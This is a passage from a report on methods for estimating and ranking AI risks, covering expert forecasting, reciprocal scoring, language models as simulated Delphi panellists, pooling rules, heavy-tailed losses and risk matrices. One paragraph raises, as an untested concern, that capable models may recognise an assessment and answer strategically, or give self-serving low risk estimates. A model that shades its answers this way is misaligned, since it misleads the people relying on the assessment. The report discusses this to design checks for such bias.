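Breaking the path to catastrophe into steps is a more systematic way to find early signs. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name events that would raise or lower their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

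The researchers rated each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove, on average. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the authorities responding ineffectively, so it would give a clear signal only after a disaster. The second, at 3.55%, was about AI systems taking basic rights or assets from many people in a country by 2030. The most informative of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

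These ratings came from only eight people, all fairly skeptical about AI risk, who made some of their forecasts very quickly. The ratings measure how much the forecasters *expected* to change their minds. It is still unknown whether they will, or whether they would be right to.

The method could help organisers choose better seeds, but it can't make the whole chain testable. Suppose two experts both give a 10% chance that, by 2028, a test will show an AI system can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The first expert gives a 20% chance that someone will then try to use such a system, and a 5% chance that the attempt will cause a pandemic. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. The second expert gives 50% and 20% for the later steps, for a total of 1%. The organisers can soon score the first step, but the tenfold disagreement comes entirely from the other two. If no system passes the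 test by 2028, nobody will ever score those conditional forecasts.

A shared chain of steps may not suit both experts. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so the steps that matter to one may not appear in the other's reasoning.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another approach scores people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, so it doesn't require knowing the true answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and scores higher the closer they come. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

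They tested this on ten short-term questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, the study had 1,284 online participants. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. These are the groups' median errors, relative to the average of the control group (lower is better):

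| What the prizes rewarded | Error of best guess | Error over all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Neither | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For best guesses, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy. For whole distributions, it worked slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both incentives clearly worked better than no incentive.

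This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but superforecasters tend to be close to the truth on the kind of questions used. If a panel is badly wrong, the method rewards people for matching its error. Someone who believed AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but knew that the other group's median would be about 0.4%, would earn the most by answering 0.4%. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with strong track records are unlikely to be biased, but it is disputed whether those track records mean anything for catastrophic AI risk.

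Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may also settle on an answer that takes little effort. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if they agree, so once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it. The paper proposes including at least one forecaster whom the others know will always do the serious modelling. This relies on careful forecasters reaching the same answer, which the adversarial collaboration suggests they won't.

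Reciprocal scoring looks more promising for questions on which careful people tend to agree but nobody can observe the answer. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how 13 policies or policy combinations would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and their estimates converged. An AI panel could use the same approach for the companion question about how much fraud would have happened without AI.

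### The case against a single probability

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that asking for a probability is often a mistake because it combines randomness with ignorance, and ignorance is the larger part of our uncertainty about AI catastrophes. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that between one and four of the six sides have a star. If you assumed the hidden sides were like the visible ones, you would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but that number alone doesn't show that you haven't seen half the die.

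The first figure, 1/6, is the **Belief** in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The second, 4/6, is its **Plausibility**, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. An expert can divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn derives a probability from these by ignoring the last part:

*Probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)*

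An expert who assigns 25% to evidence for catastrophe, 75% to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance gets a probability of 25%. So does an expert who assigns 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance. A regulator would want to know which expert gave the estimate, since the second is giving little more than a guess. Lohn also shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could in principle agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence for safety. If both assign 0.05% for, skeptics who assign 49.95% against get a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned group that assigns 0.15% against gets 25%.

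Combining experts' estimates is harder in this system. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If it is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%, lower than either expert's figure, because the rule treats them as independent sources of evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. A simple average would give 17.5%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have had less practice with them.

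The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a disaster costing 10 billion. On average it pays for itself if the disaster's chance is above 0.1%, so a regulator who buys it is acting as if the chance were at least that high. Knowing that the Belief is 0.05% and the Plausibility 50% isn't enough to decide whether to buy it, because the threshold lies between them. Always acting on Plausibility would mean spending heavily on anything poorly understood, while most new dangers would be ignored if regulators always acted on Belief. A cautious regulator might reasonably pay more than the average loss, so the choice doesn't reveal exactly what they believe. They still need some way to get from the evidence to a decision.

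Seed questions also need probabilities, since the Classical Model can't score an expert who says only that an event is between 5% and 60% likely. Lohn advises still asking for a probability, but adding two questions about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. For an AI panel, this would add little work and would distinguish an expert's considered 1% from a 1% given by an expert who has no idea.

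## Can language models serve as panellists?

Every extra question takes more of the experts' time. Each panellist in the Delphi survey rated only about eight of the 24 risks, and SaferAI's ransomware scenario alone required each expert to make 50 best guesses, twice. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. When new evidence arrives later, there is rarely money to bring the panel back.

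Lorenz and Fritz therefore tried replacing the experts with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rerunning SaferAI's ransomware exercise took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Both models are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better than the results below suggest.

### A panel of simulated experts

Each panel had five members, all run on the same model but given different roles, such as a malware analyst from an anti-virus lab or a former intelligence analyst. The procedure followed the Delphi method, except that a language model also acted as mediator, summarising the panel's estimates and arguments between rounds. The researchers then combined the final answers using a mean, a median or (for quantiles) an equally weighted pool.

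Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on figures they could check, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel | Averaging the other agents' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
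| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations between estimates and true values ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero, so the panels had been using real knowledge about the agents.

This kind of question is fairly easy because the panel can often place the missing figure between those of similar agents. On CyberGym, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent had beaten every agent the panel could see. The test also used only one round, so it could not show whether revision helps.

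The simulated experts were worse at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that they never meant these ranges as calibrated intervals, which the Classical Model would need. On ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contained only four of the answers could score at most about 0.002 for statistical accuracy.

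### Agreement with human experts

Lorenz and Fritz then reran three studies that had used human experts. In one, an earlier project by some of the SaferAI team, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in creating malware with help from AI. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Both models were therefore closer to that panel than the other human panel was, which is encouraging but doesn't show which estimates were accurate.

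In the ransomware scenario, the models' medians were close to the human ones for probabilities but not for quantities with no upper limit. These are the medians for the most capable AI in the study:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attackers × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

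Expected harm is proportional to the product in the last row. Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would multiply the estimate by about 19, which could easily move ransomware from the middle of a ranking to the top.

SaferAI's own simulated experts, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from the same nine people in the opposite direction. Murray and colleagues report that their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply through the model, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Some simulated estimates even fell as the hypothetical AI became more capable, although the instructions stated that it could still do all the easier tasks. This matters for SaferAI's results, since simulated experts supplied the estimates for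 eight of its nine scenarios. (Fritz is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.)

The third study was the 2018 ice-sheet panel. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 mm and both models' medians were about 65 mm. By 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, Lorenz and Fritz found that the models stayed close to the human medians near known baselines and diverged from them further away. Questions about AI catastrophe are very far from any known baseline.

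The simulated experts also varied less than their descriptions suggest. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between models was still 4.4 points, but the gap between personas fell to 0.5, so five personas on one model provide close to a single opinion.

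Convergence can also remove a correct answer. The ransomware worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth Opus 4.1 expert first answered $575,000, then cut this to $275,000 because the summary showed that its answer was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

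### Live forecasting results

Forecasting tournaments are a stricter test because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus runs a series in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Many of the bots search for news and combine several forecasts, which makes them more elaborate than one model playing a role.

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals', averaged over the questions. Zero is a tie, and −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, give these scores for teams of the ten best bots:

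| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals were still ahead in the latest results, posted on 1 December 2026, but by so little that chance could easily explain the lead (p = 0.935). The best individuals were still human, with professionals taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

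A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer tournament, far worse than the best ten. The spring tournament showed the same pattern, and it was an out-of-sample test because Wilson chose the ten by their scores on separate questions. At least for bots, dropping the poor performers clearly works better than averaging all of them.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute relies on a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving AI systems against that 2024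 baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raises a different problem, which is that forecasters see the market price before answering the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they had seen. None reliably beat it, including the superforecasters' median. A tie on those questions may therefore show only that both sides stayed close to the price.

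The Metaculus Cup avoids the frozen baseline because people and bots compete at the same time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, partway through the summer contest. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

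Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Whether that skill carries over to catastrophic risks is as uncertain for AI systems as for people.

### What seed questions can test in a model

A model may have learned the answer to a seed question during training, and a good score would then show only that it remembers. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking the models for Cybench results without showing them any other agents' results. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, roughly three to four times as large as when the models saw other agents' results. The panels also did nearly as well on results published after the models' training data ended. Memory therefore explains little of their success on Cybench, but organisers would have to repeat such checks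 for every seed question based on past data.

Seed questions about the future avoid the problem. The draft questions about spring 2027 would work for a model as well as for a person, provided the organisers record the model's answers before the figures are published. They should also hide the human experts' answers from the model, as Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from its bots, because a model that copied a good panel would score well without adding anything.

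Models don't get tired, which is a clear advantage when it takes about 300 questions to tell an expert who says 0.1% from one who says 1%. For the BountyBench test, Lorenz and Fritz put 600 queries to GPT-5.1 in 34 minutes for $119. Someone would still have to write 300 suitable questions, and the score would apply only to the model version, instructions and tools that were tested.

Testing several copies of a model on seed questions doesn't make them independent experts. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9, the survey-sampling formula used earlier for seeds would count them as about 1.1 independent experts. Adding 20 personas of one model to a panel of nine people, all with equal weights, would give that model 69% of the total weight. Organisers should merge the personas' answers to each question and score the result as one panellist. Models from different companies may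 also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. Organisers can look for this by checking whether the models miss the same seed questions in the same direction.

Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models to estimate AI risk is circular, because the models are the same kind of system as the one under assessment. They add that more capable models may become aware of the assessment and answer strategically. A developer also benefits if its model gives low estimates of AI risk, and training could unintentionally push answers that way.

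This concern has been argued but not yet measured. On the ransomware quantities, Sonnet 4.5's estimates were often below those of the human experts and Opus 4.1's were far above them, although Anthropic made both models. The two studies used different instructions, but the results don't suggest a consistent bias in the company's favour. Organisers could test for such a bias by asking each model to forecast the same figure for its own developer and for competitors, such as the number of security incidents each company will disclose next quarter. A model could answer those questions well and still give biased estimates of distant catastrophes, as could human experts, some of whom work for AI companies.

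### Which jobs suit them

The safest use of language models is to draft questions and test their wording, because people still make the final decisions. For example, a trial run costing a few dollars could have exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question before any human expert saw the worksheet. This is only one case, though, and nothing in Opus 4.1's written explanations indicated which starting figure it had used. Organisers should prompt each model to give its interpretation of the question and its starting figure.

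Models could also supply provisional estimates for entries that would otherwise get none. This is more defensible for probabilities than for open-ended quantities. An estimate that is too low could keep an entry at the bottom of the list, where nobody checks it. One safeguard is to use models from at least two companies and send an entry to human experts if the models disagree widely, or if the highest estimate would make it a priority. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between models is a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within one panel. Models could also update estimates cheaply. For example, adding ice-sheet observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%.

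The tournament results are good enough to justify letting a strong forecasting system join the panel. It should have one seat, answer the same future seeds as everyone else and meet the same cut-off. In the spring tournament, the bot team beat the professionals on numerical questions by 3.5 points, though there were fewer than 30 of them. A system that passes could reasonably have its own weight on questions about next year's fraud losses. The case is much weaker for catastrophes, because the models' estimates diverge most on questions about the distant future and organisers can't use the seeds to tell which model is right. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to be more sceptical of estimates from AI, even accurate ones, so organisers should publish the ranking with and without the model's answers.

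## How can the expected harm of rare and frequent risks be compared?

Expected harm puts AI harms that happen every day on the same scale as those that may never happen. But their ranking can depend on how organisers combine the experts' probabilities and on the largest loss they are willing to consider.

Here is an invented comparison. A frequent risk, such as a type of fraud, causes 100,000 incidents a year at an average cost of $50,000, or $5 billion a year. A rare risk, such as an attack that disables a large country's power grid, would cost $1 trillion if it happened. The rare risk's expected harm depends on its chance of happening:

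| Chance within five years | Expected harm over five years | Average per year | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $2 billion | Frequent |
| 2.5% | $25 billion | $5 billion | Equal |
| 5% | $50 billion | $10 billion | Rare |

The break-even chance is the frequent risk's cost over five years divided by the cost of the rare event, which is $25 billion / $1 trillion, or 2.5%. To rank the two risks, the organisers only need to know whether the true chance is above or below 2.5%. If every expert gives a figure below 1%, refining the probability is unlikely to change the order.

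The break-even chance also depends on the other estimates. If the real number of incidents is 200,000 rather than 100,000, the frequent risk costs $10 billion a year and the break-even chance rises to 5%. If instead the attack would cost $3 trillion, the break-even chance falls to about 0.8%.

### How the pooling rule can decide the order

Suppose nine experts put the chance of the attack at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. The organisers could take the mean of the probabilities (the linear pool described earlier), the median, or the geometric mean of the odds. An expert's odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). For the geometric mean, the organisers would multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability.

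The three rules give very different answers, shown here with the expected harm per year in brackets:

| Pooling rule | One expert in ten says 10% | Three experts in ten say 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 1.09% ($2.2 billion) | 3.07% ($6.1 billion) |
| Median | 0.1% ($0.2 billion) | 0.1% ($0.2 billion) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% ($0.3 billion) | 0.41% ($0.8 billion) |

With one dissenter, the frequent risk ranks first under every rule, although the estimates differ about tenfold. With three dissenters, the rare risk ranks first under the mean and second under the other two rules. If the frequent risk cost only $1 billion a year, one dissenter would be enough to put the rare risk first under the mean.

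*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues for taking the mean of the experts' probabilities. The mean suits a panel whose members use rival models of the world when one model is roughly right but nobody knows which. It also suits calculations of expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Nine of the experts' estimates each imply a loss of $0.2 billion a year, and the tenth implies $20 billion. The average of these losses is $2.2 billion, the same as the loss calculated from the pooled probability.

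The mean also keeps related probabilities consistent. In the post's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each event a probability of one third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. The geometric mean would cause the same problem if organisers split a risk into scenarios and pooled the answers for each one.

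The median is safer when an extreme answer is probably a mistake. One reply to the post gives the example of nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets seem well worth buying.

Another reply gives a case with the same numbers where the dissenter is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess from the length of the sequence and say about one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says one in ten. No formula that uses only the numbers can give a good answer in both cases, so organisers have to read the experts' reasons.

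The main argument for the geometric mean of the odds is its accuracy. Commenters on the post report that it and the median consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. One commenter also simulated experts who watch the same situation develop for different lengths of time. Averaging the odds worked better than averaging the probabilities because it gives extreme answers more influence, and the experts who had watched longest tended to give the most extreme answers.

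The influence of low estimates on the geometric mean is a danger when an expert is overconfident. If one of the nine had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 0.16% to 0.04%, while the mean would fall only from 1.09% to 1.08%. If an expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said.

None of these rules suits experts who have separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a 0.1% chance, and two experts each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. All three rules would give 1%, but the combined evidence justifies a chance of about 9%, because each piece multiplies the odds by about ten.

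The mean seems the best default for ranking AI risks by expected harm, because much of the disagreement comes from different views of how the technology will develop. The choice of average can matter a lot. For the 0.1% and 25% chances of AI catastrophe that Lohn discusses, the mean is about 12.6%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%. Organisers should publish the median next to the mean.

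Performance weights could move the result either way. In the panel with one dissenter, the weighted mean is 0.1% plus 9.9 percentage points times the dissenter's share of the weight. The rare risk ranks first if that share is above about 24% with the weighted mean, 50% with a weighted median, or 69% with a weighted geometric mean of the odds.

The pooled chance would be 0.1% if the dissenter did badly on the seed questions and got no weight, and 10% if the dissenter got all the weight, as can happen with an optimised cut-off. The expected harm would be either $0.2 billion or $20 billion a year, depending on answers to a few seed questions about other subjects. Organisers should therefore cap any one expert's weight on questions like this and also show the ranking with equal weights.

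### Curves of size against frequency

When the rare risk has a 2.5% chance, the two invented risks have the same expected harm, but they are very different problems. One costs about $5 billion every year, and the other costs nothing in nearly every year. An **exceedance curve** shows the difference by plotting each size of loss against how often losses exceed it. A 2.5% chance over five years is about 0.5% a year, so some points on the two curves are:

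| Loss in one year | Chance that the frequent risk exceeds it | Chance that the rare risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| $4 billion | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| $6 billion | Nearly 0% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | Nearly 0% | 0.5% |
| $1.1 trillion | Nearly 0% | 0% |

The expected yearly loss is the area under the curve. For the frequent risk, this is 100% × $5 billion, and for the rare one it is 0.5% × $1 trillion. Both come to $5 billion. However, a $6 billion fund would cover the losses from the frequent risk in almost any year, but less than 1% of the damage if the rare event happened.

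The frequent risk's curve drops sharply because the example assumes that incidents are independent, so the yearly total hardly varies. If a new AI tool could suddenly make every fraudster more effective, the total might double in some years and the curve would slope more gently.

Curves drawn from real data usually slope. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, plotted one for falls in output per person, using ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. About 11% of country-years were in periods with falls of at least 15%, and 1.1% were in periods with falls of more than 50%. Raising the threshold to more than three times its original level reduced the share of country-years to about a tenth.

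An AI panel could produce such a curve with little extra work. Murray and colleagues want their risk models to support claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", and each claim is one point on an exceedance curve. An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles give three points on the curve. For a rare risk, organisers could ask experts for the chance that losses exceed $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, then pool the answers for each amount.

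### When a few events dominate

The right-hand end of an exceedance curve can matter more than the rest. A distribution has a **heavy tail** (or fat tail) if losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Definitions differ, but a common one requires the probability of exceeding a given loss to fall more slowly than exponentially as the loss increases.

If losses have an exponential distribution, the largest 1% of events account for about 6% of the expected total. If the distribution instead has a very heavy tail, with the chance of exceeding a loss proportional to 1/loss<sup>1.1</sup>, the largest 1% account for about two-thirds, so a study of only the other 99% would miss most of the harm.

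Climate change may be a real example of rare outcomes accounting for much of the expected harm. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less. Quiggin points out that most things people insure against, such as car crashes, are also this unlikely in any one year.

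Past averages, like incident counts, are a poor guide to such risks. If the invented attack has a 0.5% chance each year, its expected cost is $5 billion a year, but the average annual cost over any 20-year period would be either zero or at least $50 billion.

The example has so far assumed that the attack would cost exactly $1 trillion. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance over five years of a loss of at least $1 trillion, and that the loss could be much larger. The expected harm then depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer, and on the largest loss the organisers are willing to count. In this table, any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap:

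| Cap on the loss | Expected harm per year if tenfold larger losses are 10 times rarer | Expected harm per year if they are 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $10 trillion | $6.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $100 trillion | $11.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

If tenfold larger losses are 100 times rarer, the rare risk's estimate levels off at about $4 billion as the cap rises, and the frequent risk still ranks first. If they are ten times rarer, the rare risk ranks first once the cap exceeds about $4.5 trillion, although the chance of a trillion-dollar loss is 1% in both cases.

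### Can an expected loss be infinite?

With the slower decline, each tenfold increase in the cap adds another $4.6 billion a year, so the expected loss would be infinite without a cap. Losses in dollars can't exceed the value of everything people own, so the expected dollar loss must be finite. But Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss can be infinite in economic models of welfare, a result known as the dismal theorem.

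Suppose the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is, so people have to estimate its width from past data, which contain few extreme events. After allowing for the possibility that the true curve is wider than the estimate, the combined distribution has a heavy tail, unlike a bell curve, and the probability falls only as a power of the logarithm of the harm.

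Harm grows exponentially with its logarithm, *x*. Suppose the chance of an outcome near *x* is 0.01/*x*³. When *x* is 5, the harm is 148 units, and the harm multiplied by its chance is about 0.01. This product rises to about 0.2 when *x* is 10 and about 600 when *x* is 20. More extreme outcomes keep adding larger amounts to the expected harm, so the total has no finite value. Harm can grow this large in Weitzman's model because the standard formula he uses lets welfare fall without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

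Nordhaus objects that the formula has absurd consequences. If a society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, the formula would tell it to pay however tiny the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail isn't enough to produce an infinite loss. In a simplified version of the model, a number for how strongly people dislike risk has to exceed the tail's exponent by more than one. (A lower exponent means a heavier tail.)

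The record of falls in output gave an exponent of about 4.2. Even if it were 3, the measure of risk aversion would have to be above 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. But for falls of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from one disaster in Liberia. A global catastrophe could also be worse than any national one, because no unaffected countries would be left to help.

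The two economists also disagreed about how to combine evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Nordhaus replied that combining studies with separate data should narrow the range. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits might give 0.36, while the limit from all the data together is 0.02. Weitzman had answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models. The right method depends on why the estimates differ, as it does when pooling experts' estimates.

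Weitzman also argued there that capping the harm or cutting off the tail removes the infinity but doesn't solve the problem, because the answer may then depend heavily on where analysts set the cap or cutoff. The table of caps shows this dependence. By 2013, in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman called the infinite result "absurd" and valued it mainly as a "warning flag" about extreme outcomes. Nordhaus largely agrees with the warning and names asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the possible events that justify attention to tails.

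Nordhaus suggests a test, using the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with minimum probabilities of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends heavily on those rarer earthquakes.

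Organisers can test an AI ranking in the same way by recalculating it with several caps. If the order changes, they should report the cap at which it does and ask the experts specifically about losses that large. Neither this test nor seed questions about ordinary losses can measure how heavy the tail is.

### Why severity scores are not expected harm

Many organisations avoid these difficulties by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. They often show the result as a risk matrix, a grid whose cells are labelled low, medium or high risk. This method is quick, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

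Suppose a risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its severity. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 10% within five years, and 5 means the event is almost certain. On the financial levels from the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, a $50,000 fraud is "minor", or 2, and a $1 trillion attack is "catastrophic", or 5. An almost certain fraud then scores 5 × 2 = 10, and a rare attack scores 1 × 5 = 5. If the attack has a 5% chance, its expected harm is $50 billion, compared with about $50,000 for the fraud, but it has half the score. If its chance were 0.1%, its expected harm would be 50 times smaller and its score would still be 5.

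The result also depends on what the assessor counts as one event. An assessor who scored the fraud's yearly total of $5 billion would rate it "severe" (4), which would double its score to 20.

Like the Delphi survey's mean severity, the product of a likelihood score and a severity score doesn't account for the amounts those scores represent. Suppose each step on both scales means a tenfold increase. A risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity then has the same expected harm as one that scores 3 on both, because the second is 100 times likelier and 100 times less severe. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second. Adding them would correctly give 6 for both, but this works only if the steps on the two scales are equally large.

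Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

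A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as "high", and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65. Its one high rating makes it a medium risk, although its expected harm is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.4. Both ratings are low, so it is a low risk, but its expected harm is 0.14. In this example, every medium risk has a smaller expected harm than every low risk.

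Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). The matrix put the real infections in broadly the right order, but its "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found smaller risks rated above larger ones only after adding invented infections that fitted the general pattern in the data. Two invented infections with values of 0.2 and 0.5 were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated value of 10 was rated low.

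They conclude that the problem had limited practical scope in this case, and that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't drive them. AI risk lists are probably a harder case, because they put everyday errors next to catastrophes that have never happened. A matrix could still help organisers decide which entries to estimate first, provided they don't discard a severe risk just because its likelihood score is 1.

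## Should priorities follow expected harm alone?

The expected-harm comparisons so far were mostly in dollars. When a ranking also includes deaths, lost privacy and damaged elections, someone has to choose how to weigh them, and no measurement can settle whether 100 deaths are worse than a billion-dollar loss. People also disagree about whether catastrophes deserve more priority than their expected harm implies, and about whether to start with the largest risks or those cheapest to reduce.

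### Exchange rates between harms

In *Adolescent Vulnerability*, a chapter on threats to teenagers, Fischhoff and Willis divide priority-setting into two stages. Analysts describe the size of each threat, which is largely a scientific task, and then someone decides how much weight each threat deserves, which is largely a matter of values. The stages overlap because even choosing a unit of harm involves a value judgement. Suppose one AI risk would kill 1,000 people, each with eight years left to live, and another would kill 300 teenagers, each with 65 years left. The first would cause more deaths, but the second would take away more years of life (19,500 against 8,000).

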